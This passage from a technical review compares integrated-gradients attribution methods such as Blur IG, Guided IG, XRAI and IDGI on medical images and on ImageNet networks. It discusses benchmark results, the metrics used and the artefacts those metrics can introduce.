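Xu and colleagues make a stronger case for Blur IG with two examples. The first scan shows moderate retinopathy, with exudates, haemorrhages and microaneurysms. IG from a noise baseline highlights the exudates, but also a bright spot of camera glare on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Blur IG highlights the lesions but not the glare. Grad-CAM's map is too coarse to show individual lesions.

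In the second scan, new vessels on the optic disc are critical to the diagnosis. Grad-CAM gives that area only negative scores. IG and Blur IG mark the vessels, but IG also marks many spots with no apparent clinical meaning. Blur IG highlights other vessels that may be beaded, another sign of severe disease.

Blur IG's maps agree better with what an eye specialist would look for, but if the glare raises the network's predicted grade, the map that marks the glare is more faithful to the network. Painting out the glare and running the network again would help show whether it raises the grade. Xu and colleagues made a similar check for the eggnog label but don't report one for the retinal scans.

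### Guided IG with and without anchors

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested Guided IG on 165 scans, also using an Inception-v4 network. The table gives the localisation AUC for each baseline. Blur IG has the same score throughout because it doesn't use these baselines.

| Method | Black | Black and white | Two random |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| Blur IG | 0.830 | 0.830 | **0.830** |
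| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.619 | 0.544 | 0.510 |
| Guided IG, 10 anchors | 0.850 | 0.837 | 0.751 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.792 |
| Guided IG, 40 anchors | **0.865** | **0.851** | 0.794 |
| XRAI with IG | 0.793 | 0.810 | 0.793 |
| XRAI with Guided IG, no anchors | 0.630 | 0.629 | 0.573 |
| XRAI with Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.788 |

Here Grad-CAM, at 0.837, beats both Blur IG and IG with a black baseline. IG beats Blur IG by 0.003, after losing to it by the same margin in the earlier study, so the order of the three methods evidently isn't stable.

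With a black baseline, Guided IG with 20 anchors, which keep its path close to the straight line, scores 0.030 higher than IG. Doubling the anchors barely raises the score. Removing them lowers it to 0.619, below the 0.643 of an edge detector that doesn't use the network, whereas on ImageNet removing them raised the score. With two random images as the baseline, the anchored version leads IG by only 0.001.

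Even the unbounded method's AUC of 0.619 may overstate its performance. Fundus photographs usually show a round retina on a black background, and a black baseline gives that background an attribution of exactly zero. If the background fills 20 per cent of the picture and the test ranks pixels by the size of their attributions, a map that is random inside the retina gets an AUC of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. With random baselines, the background changes along the path and can receive attribution. The unbounded method's AUC is then 0.510, close to chance. The black background could also raise the AUC of every other method that uses a black baseline, including IG.

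The reason the unbounded path fails is still unknown. Kapishnikov and colleagues observe that Guided IG "seems reliant on anchor points" on these scans. They argue that anchors generally keep the path away from unfamiliar images, which may apply here, but they don't test this on retinal scans. A network trained to find small dark spots might respond to pixels that are still black partway along the path as if they were lesions. Tracking the predicted grade along the path would be a simple first test.

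### Why averaging can hide small lesions

SmoothGrad and XRAI, which helped on everyday photographs, lowered the scores here. SmoothGrad cut IG's AUC from 0.833 to 0.637 and that of Guided IG with 20 anchors from 0.863 to 0.645, leaving both level with the edge detector. XRAI lowered IG's AUC less, to 0.793 with a black baseline. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that sparse maps may suit retinal scans better.

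XRAI's algorithm could cause this in two ways. It requires segments to have at least 20 pixels, so the smallest lesions can't have a region of their own. It also expands each segment by 5 pixels, so a lesion of 5 × 5 pixels sits in a region of up to 15 × 15. At that size, eight-ninths of the region is healthy tissue with the same score as the lesion.

Scores within a lesion can also cancel out. In a retinal example from the original IG paper, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive scores around the edges of lesions and negative scores inside them. *Case Study* (2017), which applies IG to retinopathy detection, also reports signs that vary between neighbouring pixels. Suppose the 16 edge pixels of the small lesion score +2 each and the 9 inner pixels score −3 each. The total is 32 − 27 = 5, or about 0.02 per pixel when averaged over 225 pixels. A patch of healthy tissue with a steady score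 of 0.03 would rank higher, although the network responds strongly to the lesion.

XRAI's grouping does no harm when the pixel scores are poor. With two random baselines, XRAI scores 0.793 and IG alone scores 0.791. XRAI also slightly improves unbounded Guided IG with every baseline.

The noise that SmoothGrad adds may be the problem. A dog is still visible under moderate noise, but a faint dot a few pixels wide may not be. If the network can't detect the dot in most of the noisy copies, the average map will miss it too. The noise also changes the black background, which may then no longer score zero. Neither explanation has direct experimental support, and SmoothGrad doesn't always make results worse. When Van Craenendonck and colleagues applied it to plain gradients from a ResNet50 network, it was the best of ten methods at finding soft exudates.

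### Independent tests on medical images

The retinal results for all three methods come from Google. Van Craenendonck and colleagues' comparison includes IG and Grad-CAM but none of the three, and *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tests only Grad-CAM and a closely related method, on 49 scans. The Van Craenendonck comparison also shows how much a test's resolution matters. It divides each scan into a 10 × 10 grid and compares the 15 highest-scoring cells with the 15 that contain the most lesion. Grad-CAM came first, with 51 per cent agreement. Its coarse map loses little on such a grid, but it can't trace a microaneurysm pixel by pixel.

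Arun and colleagues, whose randomisation check XRAI failed, also independently tested how well XRAI and seven other methods located collapsed lungs and pneumonia on chest X-rays. The test sets contained 246 positive cases of collapsed lung and 601 of pneumonia. They used the area under the precision-recall curve instead of AUC, because a large healthy background can inflate AUC. They also included a control that the Google papers lack, a fixed map made by averaging the annotations from the other X-rays.

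| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | **0.404** | **0.596** |
| XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average annotation, the same for every X-ray | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI was the only method significantly better than the fixed map on both tasks, though its results on collapsed lungs varied widely (mean 0.224, standard deviation 0.240). IG with SmoothGrad was the worst of the eight on both tasks, which agrees with the retinal result. XRAI may have done well because pneumonia often fills a large connected area and the annotators marked it with boxes. The networks trained on annotations still did significantly better, and Arun and colleagues recommend using one when the aim is to find the abnormality. They add that a classifier may rely on clues outside the marked area, such as a chest tube, which implies a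 collapsed lung.

Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, tested XRAI's region step separately. Their network decided whether a patient had received a contrast agent, which makes blood vessels stand out on a CT scan. It was right 99.4 per cent of the time. A clinical expert helped mark the relevant anatomy on 290 slices, an average of 3.6 per cent of each image. Brocki and colleagues then fed different pixel scores into XRAI's segments and measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is the same as F1 for two masks. They did this once with signed scores and once with absolute values:

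| Pixel scores | Dice, signed | Dice, absolute |
|---|---|---|
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.51 | **0.64** |
| IG, black baseline | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | **0.58** | 0.55 |
| Gradient | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Random | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The first row, with signed scores, is standard XRAI. Taking absolute values raised its score by a quarter and nearly doubled the score for the black baseline, as one would expect if positive and negative scores had been cancelling inside regions. Brocki and colleagues found that masking the pixels with the lowest signed IG scores quickly reduced the network's accuracy, so many negative scores must have marked evidence for the correct answer. Absolute values recover this evidence, but XRAI can then no longer distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

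SmoothGrad did well in this study, with a pixel-level AUC of 0.92 using absolute values, slightly above IG's 0.91. The anatomy included the heart and aorta, which are much larger than a microaneurysm, so the result is consistent with the idea that noise mainly hides small details. The study also measured overlap and faithfulness separately. Black-baseline IG had the second-best Dice score with absolute values, but it was the worst of the seven methods at ranking pixels by their effect on the network's accuracy.

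Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, tested XRAI and Guided IG on brain tumours and chest X-rays. They compared the maps with radiologists' outlines of the tumours, but only by eye. They preferred XRAI and ScoreCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights feature maps by the network's confidence. They also scored the maps with performance information curves. On the tumours, a random map scored highest, with an SIC of 0.705 against 0.574 for XRAI and 0.536 for Guided IG. On the X-rays, Guided IG came first with 0.735, but the random map (0.683) still scored higher than XRAI (0.610).

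The random map may have succeeded because Brima and Atemkeng measured information from the image's brightness histogram instead of its compressed file size. A histogram records how many pixels have each brightness but not where they are, so, unlike file size, it doesn't penalize maps that restore scattered pixels. They advise caution with the SIC results, which are a poor basis for ranking XRAI and Guided IG on medical images.

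## Retests by later authors on newer networks

Between 2023 and November 2026, five papers reported new tests of Blur IG and Guided IG on ImageNet photographs. Some used vision transformers, which read an image as a grid of patches. Four of the papers introduce a competing method, such as Spectral IG or Manifold-Aligned Guided IG, and each new method comes first or close to first in its own paper. The researchers had a reason to choose tests and settings that suited their own method, but no obvious reason to favor Blur IG or Guided IG over the other. Their comparisons between the older methods are therefore more useful than the results for their new methods, although they mostly ran the older methods at default settings.

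None of the five papers tests XRAI, so they give no evidence on whether its lead in localisation holds on newer networks. Brima and Atemkeng tested it in 2024, but on medical images.

### IDGI: crediting each step along the gradient

In 2023, Yang and colleagues introduced Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), which can use the path of IG, Blur IG or Guided IG. It keeps the images along the path but changes how each step divides the credit. If g is the gradient at image xⱼ, the step to the next image adds this amount to the attribution of pixel i:

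gᵢ² / (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) × [F(xⱼ₊₁) − F(xⱼ)]

The bracket is the change in the model's output during the step, and the fraction is pixel i's share of it. The shares add up to 1, so completeness holds exactly with any number of steps. In an ordinary path method, the pixel would receive gᵢ times its own change in value.

To justify the new rule, Yang and colleagues first split each step into a part along the gradient, which points in the direction where the output rises fastest, and a part at right angles to it. To a first approximation, the second part leaves the output unchanged, but multiplying it by the gradient, pixel by pixel, still produces scores. These scores add up to zero over the whole image, and Yang and colleagues call them noise because they explain no change in the output.

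A linear model shows what else the rule removes. Take F(x, y) = 2x − y, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1):

| | x | y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, or any other path method | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| IDGI | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Difference, which IDGI treats as noise | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |

Here x raises the output by 2 and y lowers it by 1, so IG is right and IDGI gives y the wrong sign. Squares are never negative, so within each step every pixel's score has the same sign as the change in output. If the output only rises along the path, IDGI can't mark any pixel as evidence against the class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that IDGI breaks linearity, but reply that users usually want to explain one complicated network, not a weighted sum of several.

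The rule has a clear advantage for dark objects. It ignores how much a pixel's value changes from the baseline, so it can give a black pixel a score even when the baseline is black.

### Eleven classifiers and a new horizontal axis

Yang and colleagues tested the three paths with and without IDGI on 11 networks. For each network they used the 33,000 to 39,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly, with 200 steps and a black baseline for IG and Guided IG. The table gives the average over the 11 networks for four of their tests, where higher is better.

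| Test | IG | Guided IG | Blur IG | IG + IDGI | Guided IG + IDGI | Blur IG + IDGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion into a black image | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.261 | **0.433** | 0.380 | 0.379 |
| SIC, by file size | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.112 | **0.230** | 0.189 | 0.167 |
| SIC, by structural similarity | 0.193 | 0.203 | 0.184 | **0.264** | 0.250 | 0.247 |
| Localisation AUC | 0.676 | 0.674 | 0.676 | **0.796** | 0.751 | 0.748 |

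IDGI improved every path on every network, and it helped IG's original straight path most. With IDGI, that path came first on all 11 networks in all four tests. The blurred and guided paths seem to lose any advantage over plain IG when IDGI assigns the credit for each step.

The two SIC rows use the same partly restored photographs and network outputs, and differ only in the horizontal axis. The revised curves replace file size with multi-scale structural similarity, which compares a restored photograph with the original at several resolutions and equals 1 when they match.

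Blur IG beats Guided IG on all 11 networks when the axis measures file size, but the order reverses on all 11 when it measures structural similarity. One possible reason is that file size penalises maps with scattered top scores. Structural similarity gives smoother curves, but that doesn't make it the better measure of what a classifier can use.

### The 2024 reproduction

Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated most of these tests without proposing a rival method. They ran them with 128 steps on 10 of the 11 networks, using versions from a different software library. They had to write much of the evaluation code because the published code did not include it. They left out localisation because the ImageNet segmentation data exists in three versions and none of the earlier papers specifies which it used.

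IDGI again raised most scores, but it slightly lowered Blur IG's insertion score on MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ResNet101V2, and IG's file-size curves on ResNet152V2. All four networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Singhi and Kumari suggest that these connections might interact with IDGI, but could not show how.

Some of the exceptions may come from the rerun itself. Blur IG's file-size SIC was 0.005 on VGG16 and 0.336 on VGG19, two versions of the same design with 16 and 19 layers. In the 2023 paper the figures were 0.082 and 0.098. Blur IG also scored unusually well on MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ResNet101V2, the three networks on which IDGI failed to improve its insertion score. A difference in code or settings could explain these jumps more easily than a difference between the networks.

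The rerun also reversed the 2023 ranking of Blur IG and Guided IG. Measured by structural similarity, Blur IG had the higher SIC on all ten networks, whereas Yang and colleagues had found Guided IG higher on all 11 of theirs. Both studies nominally used the same test, so the ranking depends on implementation details as well as on the choice of test.

Singhi and Kumari found that IDGI needs many steps, because it divides each step's change in output among the pixels according to the gradient at the start of the step, which is accurate only for short steps. On DenseNet121, cutting the steps from 128 to 32 lowered the insertion score of IG with IDGI from 0.374 to 0.290, while plain IG's score fell only from 0.127 to 0.124. They also found that Blur IG's images hardly change until about the last tenth of the path, so most of its samples contribute little.

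The other weakness is in Guided IG, whose maps looked starkly different when computed on a graphics processor and on an ordinary one. A greedy path could cause this, since a rounding error can change which pixels move first and so alter every later step. Using the InceptionV3 network, Singhi and Kumari compressed each photograph as a JPEG and measured how much the map changed. On their logarithmic scale, where higher means more stable, Guided IG scored 0.8, IG 2.6 and Blur IG 3.5. With IDGI, all three scored between 8 and 9. However, the scale uses absolute changes, so part of IDGI's gain may only reflect smaller attribution scores.

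### Reveal-IG and the sign of the scores

Murphy and Shrestha published their comparison in June 2026, together with a method called Reveal-IG, which replaces each image on the path with a probability distribution over images. Every colour value of every pixel follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. On normalised pixel values, the path moves gradually from pure noise (μ = 0, σ = 1) to a noisy version of the photograph (μ at the photograph's value, σ = 0.25).

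Let G be the model's average output over images drawn from the distribution, and let ℓ = log σ². The attribution of colour value i is

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂G/∂μᵢ × dμᵢ/dt + ∂G/∂ℓᵢ × dℓᵢ/dt] dt

The first term measures the contribution from the shift in the mean, and the second measures the contribution from the shrinking noise. The scores add up to the change in the average output, so they do not exactly satisfy completeness for the photograph itself. With 50 steps and 10 random images per step, a map for ResNet-50 takes about 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.17 seconds for IG.

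The test set had 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. Murphy and Shrestha ran IG with 50 steps and Guided IG with 200 steps at the Saliency Library's default settings. For Blur IG they used 50 steps and lowered the maximum blur from the default σ = 50 to σ = 10, because the default did worse on every measure. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Network | Method | Insertion minus deletion, by size of score | Insertion minus deletion, by positive score | Share of positive score on the object | Sensitivity-n |
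|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | IG | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.518 | 0.020 |
| | Guided IG | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.579 | 0.036 |
| | Blur IG | **0.199** | 0.085 | 0.566 | 0.003 |
| | Reveal-IG | 0.196 | **0.234** | **0.596** | **0.080** |
| ViT-B/16 | IG | 0.164 | 0.209 | 0.471 | 0.023 |
| | Guided IG | 0.225 | 0.243 | 0.514 | 0.034 |
| | Blur IG | 0.366 | 0.269 | 0.524 | 0.011 |
| | Reveal-IG | **0.377** | **0.495** | **0.555** | **0.081** |

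The first two measures both restore pixels to a blurred photograph and remove them again, but they rank the pixels differently. One ranks them by absolute score, so a pixel with a score of −4 comes before one with +3. The other ranks them by positive score, which uses only the evidence for the class. On ResNet-50, switching from absolute to positive scores cuts Blur IG's result by more than half and puts it behind Guided IG.

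The blur path may explain the drop. As an image sharpens, pixels on the bright side of an edge get brighter and pixels on the dark side get darker. If the model's gradient is similar on both sides, the two sides receive scores of opposite sign. Ranking by absolute score then restores both sides early, while ranking by positive score restores only one of them early. This effect can't be decisive on every network, because Blur IG stays ahead of Guided IG on the transformer with either ranking.

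Sensitivity-n tests the signs more directly. It removes a random set S of n pixels and compares the total score of those pixels with the resulting drop in the output:

correlation between Σᵢ∈S aᵢ and F(x) − F(x without S), over many random sets

A perfect result is 1. Completeness guarantees agreement only when S is the whole image and the removed pixels take their baseline values. Guided IG scores higher than IG and Blur IG on both networks, but its correlation on ResNet-50 is only 0.036, so its scores explain about a tenth of one per cent of the variation in the output. Blur IG's 0.003 is within its margin of error (0.004) of zero, and even Reveal-IG's 0.080 is weak. The measure distinguishes between the methods, but none of them predicts well how the output changes when an arbitrary set of pixels is removed.

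The test's starting image may also partly explain Blur IG's lead on the first measure. Murphy and Shrestha blurred it with σ = 10, the same amount as the most blurred image on their Blur IG path. Blur IG therefore explains the same change that the test tracks, from that blurred copy to the photograph, while IG explains a change from a uniform image. They did not repeat the test with another starting image, so it is only an inference that this match helps Blur IG.

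### Blurred and black starting images

The tests in *FRInGe*, from May 2026, raise the same problem. The FRInGe method doesn't need a chosen baseline. It alters the photograph step by step to move the network's prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes, and integrates the gradients along the resulting images. Its target predictions lie on the shortest path from the original prediction to equal probabilities, where the distance between predictions p and q is 2 arccos(Σ √(p_c q_c)), summed over the classes c. Computing a map takes between 44 and 319 seconds, depending on the network.

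The comparison covers 1,001 ImageNet photographs and six convolutional networks. Blur IG followed 100 images from σ = 10 to the sharp photograph. The results for ResNet-50 are typical:

| Measure | IG | Guided IG | Blur IG | FRInGe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.481 | 0.527 | **0.621** | 0.581 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.183 | **0.128** | 0.161 |
| Magnitude-aligned insertion | 0.516 | 0.551 | 0.619 | **0.648** |
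| Magnitude-aligned deletion (lower is better) | 0.388 | 0.347 | 0.303 | **0.302** |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.232 | 0.175 | 0.163 | **0.150** |

Blur IG beats Guided IG, and Guided IG beats IG, on all five measures and all six networks. Magnitude-aligned insertion subtracts a penalty when the restored share of the attribution differs from the restored share of the confidence. If restoring half of the attribution restores 60 per cent of the confidence, that step scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

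The first four measures all blur the photograph, as Blur IG's path does, and *FRInGe* gives this match as a plausible reason for Blur IG's lead in insertion and deletion. Infidelity instead adds slight random noise to the photograph and measures the squared error when the attributions are used to predict the change in output. A map of zeros would score no worse than the average squared change in output, so the measure can favour attributions close to zero. On ResNet-50, several quite different methods score between 0.147 and 0.150, as they would if their predictions were all close to zero. FRInGe had an advantage over the older methods because the researchers tuned it for each network on some of the test photographs, to improve its insertion, deletion and infidelity scores.

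In November 2026, Myana and colleagues tested the older methods with 200 steps and a black baseline. Their own method, entropy-regularised IG, divides the change in output at each step as IDGI does, but with different shares:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

The temperature τ, which they set to 3, controls how much the pixels' shares of credit can differ. At a very high τ all pixels receive equal credit, so the map is perfectly steady but useless. Scores on their noise measure keep improving as τ rises, so they warn against using that measure without also testing accuracy and localisation.

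They ran six networks on ImageNet, three of them transformers, and five networks on photographs of pet breeds. Their insertion test follows that of Yang and colleagues, which starts from black, and their AIC test uses structural similarity. Counting the networks on which each method did better brings out a pattern across the papers:

| Test | Paper | Blur IG ahead | Guided IG ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
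| Insertion into a black image | Yang and colleagues | 0 | 11 |
| | Singhi and Kumari | 4 | 6 |
| | Myana and colleagues, ImageNet | 1 | 5 |
| | Myana and colleagues, pets | 0 | 5 |
| Insertion into a blurred image | *FRInGe* | 6 | 0 |
| Insertion minus deletion, blurred image, by size | Murphy and Shrestha | 2 | 0 |
| AIC, by structural similarity | Yang and colleagues | 0 | 11 |
| | Singhi and Kumari | 10 | 0 |
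| | Myana and colleagues, ImageNet | 6 | 0 |
| | Myana and colleagues, pets | 0 | 5 |

In the insertion tests, Guided IG usually scores best when the test starts from a black image, and Blur IG always does when it starts from a blurred one. This supports the suspicion that each method does best when the test starts from the same kind of image as its own path, but the papers also differ in their networks and settings, so the table can't isolate the cause. The starting image isn't the whole explanation, because all four AIC rows start from a blurred photograph and the best method still differs between papers, and between ImageNet and pets within one paper.

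Myana and colleagues ran two other ImageNet tests, deletion and overlap with the object's outline. Guided IG did worst of the three older methods in both tests on all six networks. The overlap test penalises any map that concentrates its scores in a few pixels. On ResNet101, IG with IDGI scored only 0.021 in this test, compared with 0.078 for plain IG, although IDGI had greatly improved IG's localisation AUC in 2023.

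Their timings on ResNet101, with 64 photographs at a time, were 1.6 milliseconds per step for IG, 9.4 for Blur IG and 31.7 for Guided IG. Blur IG is slower than IG because it has to blur the image at every step, and Guided IG is slower because it can't process its steps in parallel.

### Birds made of separate parts

One of the tests by Myana and colleagues comes closer to checking attributions against a known answer. It uses FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with labelled parts, such as beaks and wings. Researchers can remove a single part cleanly and measure how much the network's score drops. The importance a method assigns to a part is the sum of its attributions inside that part.

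The single-deletion score is ½ + ½ρ, where ρ is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual drops, so 0.5 means no correlation. Target sensitivity uses two other bird classes that each share two parts with the pictured bird. The map for each class should give more credit to that class's parts, and random guessing would succeed half the time.

| Network | Measure | IG | Guided IG | Blur IG |
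|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Single deletion | **0.590** | 0.437 | 0.440 |
| | Target sensitivity | **0.980** | 0.780 | 0.491 |
| VGG16 | Single deletion | **0.670** | 0.588 | 0.612 |
| | Target sensitivity | **0.920** | 0.751 | 0.582 |
| ViT-B | Single deletion | 0.650 | 0.663 | **0.668** |
| | Target sensitivity | **0.910** | 0.659 | 0.533 |

Plain IG beats both successors in five of the six rows, and Blur IG's target sensitivity is close to chance on all three networks. The cause could again be opposite signs on the two sides of an edge, which would cancel when the test adds up the scores inside a part. But IG's lead may be partly an artefact. Its scores are all rounded to two decimal places, while the other methods' scores have three, so IG's may come from an earlier publication with a different implementation.
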